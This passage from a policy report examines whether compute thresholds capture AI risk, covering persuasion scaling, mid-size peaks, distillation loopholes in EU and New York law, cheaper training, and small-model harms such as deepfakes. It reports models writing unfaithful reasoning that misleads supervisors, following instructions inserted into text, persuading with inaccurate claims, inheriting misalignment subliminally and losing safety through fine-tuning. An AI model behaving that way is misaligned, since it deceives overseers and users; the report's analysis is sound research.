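Most of the tests above measure what a model tends to do, whereas the scaling argument for compute thresholds is mainly about what it can do. The evidence that capabilities rise with size is much stronger than the evidence that harmful tendencies do. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, larger models gave more correct answers, though not fewer wrong ones. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* also found that accuracy generally rose with size. The gains in code generation that Hooker reports are further evidence of rising capability.

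Political persuasion is more directly linked to harm, and researchers have measured it on people rather than with a benchmark. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write short messages on ten US political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points, so every further point required a much larger model than the last. Some models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the best commercial models of the time.

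The researchers gave the open models the same fine-tuning, and the result held when they controlled for model family. They also tested directly for a peak by checking whether a curve fitted the data better than a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and found no evidence that it did. The advantage of larger models seemed to come mostly from writing coherently and staying on topic. The best models already did both perfectly, so more scale could add little to short messages.

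Conversations are more persuasive than single messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. It is unusually useful for judging thresholds because it measures scale in compute and its models range from 7 × 10²¹ to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes every general threshold now in law. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points of persuasion, or 1.83 among open models with identical post-training.

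Among models with their developers' own post-training, there was no reliable relationship between compute and persuasiveness. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although both took far more compute to train. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would, by the study's estimates, cover GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 but miss GPT-4o, the most persuasive of the three.

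The March version of GPT-4o also beat an August 2024 version of the same model by 3.5 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain from scale. Post-training can also help a small model catch up. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which of several replies would persuade best, and used it to choose the replies of Llama 3.1 8B. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o, although the small model still relied on GPT-4o to choose its replies.

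More persuasive models were often less accurate. With identical post-training, larger models made fewer false claims, but differences in post-training could outweigh the effect of size. In one experiment, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, about the same share as for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

### Peaks in the middle

The best evidence for a peak in bad behaviour comes from *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The models had 1 billion, 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, and the largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As size increased, accuracy fell on four tasks and rose steadily on one. On the other six, accuracy fell and then rose again, so errors peaked at a middle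 size.

Wei and colleagues tentatively suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. With the negated questions, for example, the distractor is to answer as if the "not" were missing. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models master the distractor, which makes them reliably wrong, and large models learn to ignore it. Something similar could happen with real harms if models learned to carry out dangerous requests before they became good at recognising them, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

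All four models come from one family, so differences between developers don't explain the peaks. But each curve has only four points, and the smallest model was trained on unusually little data, 40 billion tokens. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on several of the tasks. The peaks also depend on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added a worked example with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on the negated questions rose steadily with size, and accuracy on a logic task was close to perfect at every size.

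Even the largest PaLM model took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a quarter of the EU's threshold. Current laws would therefore exempt the models at the peak and the better, larger one beyond it.

In one contest task, McKenzie and colleagues found that performance rose and then fell with model size. The task tests whether a model ignores instructions inside text it is only supposed to copy or capitalise. Models did best at around 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, because smaller ones could not do the copying and larger ones increasingly followed the inserted instructions. Mid-size models were therefore the safest on this task if the danger is following such instructions.

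*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested how often models with up to 175 billion parameters changed their answers when they reasoned in writing first. If a model's answer rarely changes, the reasoning may be a justification after the fact, and people who read it to supervise the model could be misled. On six of eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model's answers changed most often. On simple addition problems, answers changed less and less often as models grew.

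Later work has not confirmed 13 billion parameters as a special size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that the turning point varied by model family, and in Llama 2 models reliance on reasoning was already falling from 7 billion parameters upwards. The measure also closely tracked accuracy, probably because a model that can answer a question immediately tends to give the same answer after reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 newer reasoning models with a different measure and found almost no relationship with size, which explained about 7% of the variation. Two models, both with 32 billion parameters, scored 56% and 81%.

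Among recent results, *SSP-Bench* (2026) comes closest to showing a mid-size peak in unsafe answers. Google's Gemma 3 models gave unsafe answers 6.2% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The rate mostly rises with size, and the final drop is only 1.1 percentage points. It would take about 8,000 independent answers from each model to distinguish a drop that small from chance.

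Two other studies show how a turning point can come from the choice of models or settings. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) claims that skill at a security assessment task peaks at an intermediate size, but the 12 models it compares come from different families and were trained differently. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a method for preventing misalignment on Nemotron 3 models. The method was ineffective at 30 billion parameters, worked well at 120 billion and had mixed results at 550 billion. The researchers had tuned its settings on the 120-billion-parameter model, which probably explains why it worked best there.

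| Result | What is highest in the middle | Same family and training? | Are mid-size models the worst? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, six tasks | Wrong answers | Yes, except for the smallest model's short training | Yes, on artificial tasks |
| *SSP-Bench* | Unsafe answers | Same family | Drop at the top too small to tell |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, commercial models | Persuasiveness | No | No; persuasion rises with compute when post-training is the same |
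| McKenzie and colleagues, inserted instructions | Resistance to the instructions | Yes, within several families | No, they are the best |
| Lanham and colleagues | Reliance on written reasoning | Yes | No, they are the best on six of eight tasks |
| *Condensing Law of Security Information* | Skill at assessing security | No | No; the measure is a skill |
| *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* | Effect of a safety method | Same family, but settings tuned for the middle model | No, the method works best there |

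Of the 27 studies that compared models by size, seven show some kind of turning point. Only one shows a real peak in bad behaviour at middle sizes, and that peak is in errors on artificial tasks. None of the 27 shows a peak in something that clearly harms people in a well-controlled comparison.

This doesn't rule out a peak in expected harm, because these studies don't measure how much people use each model. In the invented example, models A and B each did an average of $0.002 of harm per use. B did four times as much total harm only because people used it four times as often.

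## Distillation and cheaper training

Some models are far more capable than one would expect from their training compute because they learned from a stronger model. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on the output of a more capable one (the teacher). AI companies routinely do this with their own products. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) gave the example of Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from larger Gemini models to offer customers faster, cheaper models. This is a problem for compute thresholds because part of the student's ability comes from the teacher's training run, which may not count towards the student's compute total.

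### How a student learns from a teacher

To predict the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In the classic method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The developer first calculates them as follows:

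pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the teacher's score for token i, and T is a number called the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's normal probabilities, and a higher T evens them out. If three candidate words have scores of 6, 4 and 1, their probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6% at T = 1, but 69%, 25% and 6% at T = 2. The same formula turns the student's scores into its own probabilities, qᵢ. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this loss:

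Loss = λ × T² × Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) + (1 − λ) × (−log q of the correct token, at T = 1)

The sum in the first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. The second term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The student learns more from each token than it would from text alone, because the teacher's probabilities also show which other words were nearly as good as the one that came next.

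A simpler method needs only the teacher's text. The developer sends the teacher prompts, collects its answers and fine-tunes the student to predict them token by token. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, explains in *DeepSeek Distillation and AI IP Theft* that this "black-box" method is the only one available to outsiders without the teacher's parameters. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), developers can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

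### The DeepSeek students and the 2026 accusations

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, along with six distilled students. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the process in unusual detail. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which involved step-by-step reasoning, and fine-tuned open-weight Qwen and Llama models on them without reinforcement learning. The table compares four of the students with R1 and two OpenAI models. The compute figures are estimates from C = 6 × N × D, and the students' figures are for the Qwen and Llama models they were fine-tuned from.

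| Model | Pre-training compute | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Student, Llama 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, Llama 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 79.8% | 71.5% |
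| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Undisclosed | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| o1-mini | Undisclosed | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The 8-billion-parameter student scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o in maths but about the same in science, so the benefit was uneven. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on each twice, fine-tuning the student took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 0.05% of the compute already spent on it, which is too small an increase for any regulator to detect in a compute total.

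DeepSeek also tried training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning. That model scored 47.0% in maths, against 72.6% for a distilled model of the same size. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is more economical for small models, but going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

In February 2026, US companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. Just Security reports that, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made similar allegations about DeepSeek in a letter to US lawmakers, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and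 the number of exchanges does not show how much the models trained on them improved, but it suggests that the training took little compute. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Training a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token on all of them would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

### What the student picks up besides ability

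Distilled models don't reliably inherit their teacher's safety training. DeepSeek produced the 800,000 examples used to train R1's students before R1's final round of reinforcement learning, which was partly meant to make R1 harmless. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that distilled R1 models were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured a similar loss in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from 0.3% to about 16%, even though the training data was not meant to be harmful. Other kinds of fine-tuning can have the same effect. Developers can counter it by including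 refusals in the data, but a developer who only wants better maths scores may not do so. Distillation can then make a model more capable and less safe with almost no change in its training compute.

A student model could also pick up traits that don't appear in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this *Subliminal Learning*. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and removed any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers. This student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. When the teacher was a misaligned model, students trained on its numbers gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A filter for harmful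 content would not have flagged this data.

Cloud and colleagues generally found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same underlying model, so it should not normally occur when a company trains its own model on a competitor's answers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested the effect on open-weight models using LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it vanished when they fine-tuned all the parameters.

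Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When they used Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When they trained it with that prompt but tested it with none, the figure never exceeded 13.1%. It reached 97.9% when they used a prompt identifying the student as ChatGPT in both training and testing. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

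Their title is slightly overstated. They could not check whether LoRA also explains the results for GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and Cloud and colleagues had shown a similar effect without LoRA in a small image classifier. Still, the ordinary loss of refusals is probably the more serious problem for regulators, since it doesn't require a matching model or prompt.

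### Counting the compute

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model. Training the student takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. If the teacher uses 200 billion parameters per token, generating the text takes about 2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion = 4 × 10²³ FLOP, over eight times as much. The total is about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 22 times below the EU's threshold. The table also includes the compute for the teacher's discarded drafts and for training the teacher, assuming it trained on 15 trillion tokens.

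| What counts towards the total | Total | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Training the student and writing its data | 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| The same, but keeping only one in ten of the teacher's answers | 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% | 4% |
| Training the student, writing its data and training the teacher | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 184% | 18% |

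Counting the teacher's training compute would put this student above the EU's threshold but still well below 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek's students would be exempt everywhere even by this count. Pre-training R1 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which of these amounts count in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. A developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including discarded drafts, unless the data is publicly accessible. The compute used to train the teacher does not count. The student in the example would therefore cross the threshold only if its developer discarded at least 24 of every 25 answers. If the developer started from an existing model, the compute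 used to train that model would count too. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 12% of the threshold.

The exemption for public data is reasonable, since a developer may be unable to tell synthetic text on the internet from human writing. But it could also let a company publish its trillion tokens and then leave 4 × 10²³ FLOP out of the count. The Commission wants estimates accurate to within 30%, but developers who buy answers from a competitor's model usually don't know how many parameters that model uses.

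Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose adjusting for the compute saved by distillation, which they estimate at up to about tenfold. Multiplying the example's 4.5 × 10²³ by ten gives 4.5 × 10²⁴, still under the EU's threshold.

### Who becomes responsible for a derived model

The EU treats a company that distils its own model differently from an outsider that does so. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes whatever the same provider does to the model afterwards. The guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A company's distilled version of a systemic-risk model could therefore be covered as part of the original, however little compute it used. But a student model trained from scratch has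 its own pre-training run, so its developer could argue that it is a new model. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) notes that under earlier working documents, a provider's changes created a distinct model if they used more than a third of the original training compute.

The final guidelines keep the one-third rule only for developers who modify someone else's model. They become the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too. For models that don't pose systemic risk, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts.

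This rule doesn't fit distillation well, because an outsider who distils a model modifies the student, not the teacher. Suppose the developer in the example fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on the trillion teacher-written tokens. The fine-tuning takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is below 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of Llama's training compute, so the developer does not become a provider. Even if it did, the comparison would be with Llama, and the teacher's systemic-risk status would not pass to the student.

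The threshold is also very high for ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who removed the safeguards from Llama 3.1 405B would become its provider only after using about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than removing them requires. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model's risks significantly, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to support innovation. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives a first-hand report of fine-tuning that quickly changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos had suggested that US regulators count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because they estimated that general performance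 improves measurably at about that level. Neither threshold would cover the removal of safeguards, which affects a model's refusals more than its capabilities.

The EU can regulate a powerful student model without counting compute. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, imagines a company that trains a large teacher, keeps it out of the EU and sells only the student there. The student would be below the compute threshold, but the AI Act also covers models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones, as shown by suitable technical tests. That could work for a student close to the frontier, but it would be less useful for one that is a year behind and still dangerous, because the standard rises as the best models improve.

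### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's legislature tried to deal with distillation directly. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the original bill also counted a model as a frontier model if its developer distilled it from a frontier model and spent more than $5 million on the compute. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* names OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples of small models made by distillation.

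The clause would mainly have covered the more expensive student models of the largest AI companies. These models are widely used, and no US compute threshold now covers them. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas the 8-billion-parameter student in the example would cost about $310,000, including generating the teacher's text. The bill also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a small company distilling someone else's model would have been exempt. DeepSeek's students would also have been exempt, because their teacher was trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

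Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the bill as a whole. In December 2025, she proposed replacing its entire text with language almost identical to California's law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). When she signed the bill later that month, subject to agreed changes, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

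Distillation does not appear in any of these explanations. The clause probably disappeared because California's law had nothing like it, not because anyone had shown it wouldn't work. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds the compute for fine-tuning and other material changes to that of the "preceding foundation model". This would seem to cover a developer who shrinks a frontier model by deleting some of its parameters and then retrains it, but not one who trains a separate small model on the frontier model's answers.

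### Cheaper training without a teacher

Training a model to a given level of performance would take less compute over time even without distillation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The paper measured performance by how well models predict text, so the compute needed for dangerous abilities could fall at a different rate.

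The important delay for the public is the time between a capability's first appearance and its arrival on hardware that anyone can buy. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Epoch AI found that models running on a single high-end gaming card, priced under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on benchmarks. A 32-billion-parameter model fits on such a card when compressed, and training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around a third of the EU's threshold. A capability that first appears in a regulated model could therefore be available about a year later in an exempt one, which people can run at home without anyone monitoring its use.

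The largest developers can keep their lead even as training gets cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and each developer can get more capability for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, so they will usually be the first to discover a new dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues want governments to get information from those developers early and prepare defences before the capability spreads. On this view, a high compute threshold is useful for early warning, even if it can't stop the spread. If Epoch AI's estimate also holds for dangerous capabilities, governments would have about a year's warning at most.

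### The argument that small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the lead itself will eventually shrink. They start from a scaling law for a model's loss, its average error in predicting text:

Loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Because the exponent is small, each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the remaining avoidable loss. More compute cannot reduce the loss below 1.7, because human text is never fully predictable.

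They then compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8, the figure from Ho and colleagues. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 3.9 a year and the leader's by about 14. With these numbers, the gap between their models' losses peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much as the meek developer.

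If this is right, a compute threshold will eventually separate models that have nearly the same ability despite very different costs. The gap closes even faster for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues use a conservative estimate that the effective size of the model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year.

The argument's weakest assumption is probably that loss captures the abilities that matter. A tiny difference in loss could hide a rare skill, such as knowing how to fix a failed step in making a toxin. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that small differences may matter in adversarial settings, and that their result may not hold for models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data instead of a fixed body of human text. Much recent progress has come from those methods. In their own model, the leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks with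 several steps that must all succeed.

They also assume that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a later study that all three of them co-wrote, found that most of the gains it could explain came from changes that help more at larger scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also found that progress for small models had been much slower than the usual estimates imply. Small developers can make up some of the difference through distillation, but they then depend on a leading developer to train the teacher model.

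The evidence from real models is mixed. Commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have narrowed their gap to the best model on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by number of parameters, which is closer to a comparison by training compute, the gap was steady or growing.

### Compute spent on answering

A developer can also get better answers from a small model by using more compute on each one, for example by having the model reason at length or try many solutions and choose the best. None of the thresholds counts the compute used to answer users, though the EU does count the compute a teacher model uses to generate training data. The Center for Data Innovation points out that much of the cost of newer reasoning models comes from answering queries. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual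 compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10²⁶ while remaining below every general threshold. Each answer would cost far more, so the method is poorly suited to serving millions of people but practical for someone who needs only a few very good answers.

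## Harm from small models in wide use

Most people who cause harm with AI don't need a very capable model. Models far below every legal compute threshold can produce a fake nude photograph or a convincing fake voice message, and such models have been free to download for years. There is good evidence that people misuse them, but it is much harder to find out which model someone used and how much of the harm would have happened without it.

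### What a consumer computer can run

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates how little hardware an attacker would need. Puri, a researcher at the US research institute RAND, first took more than 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests, including mathematics and graduate-level science. The model size needed to beat an average of 35% fell roughly tenfold in a year, probably the year to spring 2025. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%.

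Developers now train small models on far more text, so a tenfold cut in size does not bring a tenfold cut in training compute. Training Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3.1 8B has about a ninth of the parameters but took nearly as much compute to train, 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller size mainly lets people run capable models on cheaper machines.

Puri then estimated what it would take to repeat four kinds of attack using open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

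| Campaign | Past case | What the models must produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Emails impersonating staff cost the network company Ubiquiti over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails | 15 to 30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages about the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 15 to 30 days |
| Sexual deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 app that made fake nudes from photographs of clothed people | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |
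| Voice fraud | Calls in a cloned voice asking relatives for money | One spoken reply in a live conversation | 1 to 2 seconds |

A single Nvidia V100 (an old data-centre chip) or M2 Ultra (a chip in Apple desktop computers) could handle much of the estimated range for each campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even the highest estimates. Puri had already multiplied those estimates by ten to allow for overlooked steps.

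Generating the posts for the disinformation campaign would take little compute. If the 65,000 posts average 75 tokens each, they total about 4.9 million tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 7 billion operations per token, so the whole campaign would take about 6.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A chip performing only a trillion operations per second would finish in under a day. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about ten million times as much compute as generating these posts would.

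These figures are for running a model, whereas the legal thresholds count training compute. Governments can also restrict the compute available for running models, for example through export controls on chips, so Puri asked whether a tighter limit could stop the campaigns. Such a limit would restrict ordinary users first, since Puri estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP and training an advertising recommendation system takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹.

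Puri claims that all five ordinary workloads in the comparison need more compute than any of the campaigns, but this can't be right for two of them. The paper puts a day of call-centre transcription at 10¹⁴ FLOP at most and a day of screening a company's email at 10¹⁵ at most. Even a minimal disinformation campaign, with 50,000 posts of 50 tokens from a 2-billion-parameter model, takes about 10¹⁶. The argument still holds, because a limit low enough to block that campaign would also block the protein research and the recommendation system.

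The simulations show that a lack of hardware would not stop these campaigns, but they do not show that the campaigns would succeed. Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are capable enough to run them, and concedes that nobody has fully proved this. Benchmark scores may overstate how useful a model is. The phishing simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls company email accounts, and gaining that control is probably the harder part.

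Experiments on people give some support to the assumption that small models can cause harm. In one experiment that Puri cites, participants recognised fake faces from a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Some language models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters have also matched the best commercial models of their time at political persuasion.

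### Sexual deepfakes and cloned voices

Deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of identifiable people, are probably the best-documented misuse of small models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied variants of open image models on two public sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. On Civitai they found 34,439 variants that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Most were LoRA add-ons, usually fine-tuned to produce one person's likeness. Of 2,083 deepfake variants they labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Some of the people depicted on Civitai were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

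An add-on can be made with as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A card performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would use about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in 15 minutes, roughly a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold. The underlying models are small too. The first version of Stable Diffusion, one of the two model families in the study, has about a billion parameters. Its developers reported 150,000 chip-hours of training, which suggests about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.5% of the EU's threshold. The other family, Flux, has 12 billion parameters, but its developer has not disclosed the training compute.

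Hawkins and colleagues worked from names, tags and download counts, so they could not measure how many sexual images people made. For ethical reasons, they generated no images themselves. Creators tagged 14.5% of the Celebrity variants "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". Those figures may be too low, because Civitai forbids showing real people in a sexual context, which gives creators a reason to avoid such tags.

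Surveys give a better idea of how many people are affected. In two that Hawkins and colleagues cite, 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of UK teenagers had some experience of one. Such surveys rarely establish which software the perpetrator used, but at least one popular app relied on a small model. DeepNude's developer built it on the image model pix2pix, and people downloaded the app more than 95,000 times in its first week, according to Puri.

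The evidence on voice fraud is weaker. Tiny models can produce convincing speech. In another experiment that Puri cites, people detected fake recordings only about 60% of the time, and one of the models used to make them had fewer than 10 million parameters. But it is unclear how common the fraud is. In a 2023 survey by McAfee, a security company that sells protection against scams, a quarter of US adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Puri's appendix describes this as fraud "affecting ~25% of Americans", which is misleading because one victim can have dozens of acquaintances. Reports of real attacks rarely name the model, so commercial voice-cloning services could be responsible for much of the harm.

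### Companion chatbots and minors

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, many of them created by other users. In October 2026, after the company declared bankruptcy, a coalition of state attorneys general filed a notice saying that it had more than 20 million monthly users, including children. The states accused the company of marketing the service as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

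These are allegations, and it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death. KPRC AM 950's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions that Character.AI reached a mediated settlement with one teenager's family, but a settlement doesn't establish whether a chatbot caused a death.

Tests of the service are not conclusive either. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports conversations between nine simulated users and two ordinary romantic characters in 25 scenarios. About 47% of the replies were neutral in tone and 15% were caring, though a caring reply can still contain bad advice. The researchers deliberately avoided characters such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully", which real users could choose.

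It isn't clear how much compute went into the models. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) describes the company's own Kaiju models, which have 13 billion, 34 billion and 110 billion parameters, but doesn't give a figure for training compute. The largest would need about 15 trillion tokens of training data to reach the EU's threshold, and ten times as many to reach 10²⁶ operations. The smallest would need nearly 130 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold.

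It is also unclear which model any given user was talking to. Willison (2024) quotes an August 2024 statement in which the company said it would make more use of other developers' models. The company shifted towards building on open-source models in 2025, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*.

Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind its companion-style AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which millions of people use. The developers started from Llama 3.1 and trained each version to be more engaging. They chose some of the training replies by predicting whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In week-long trials, the best-performing version raised one measure of engagement by 19.4%. The models that scored the replies started from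 Llama 3.1 70B, whose training compute is 63% of the EU's threshold.

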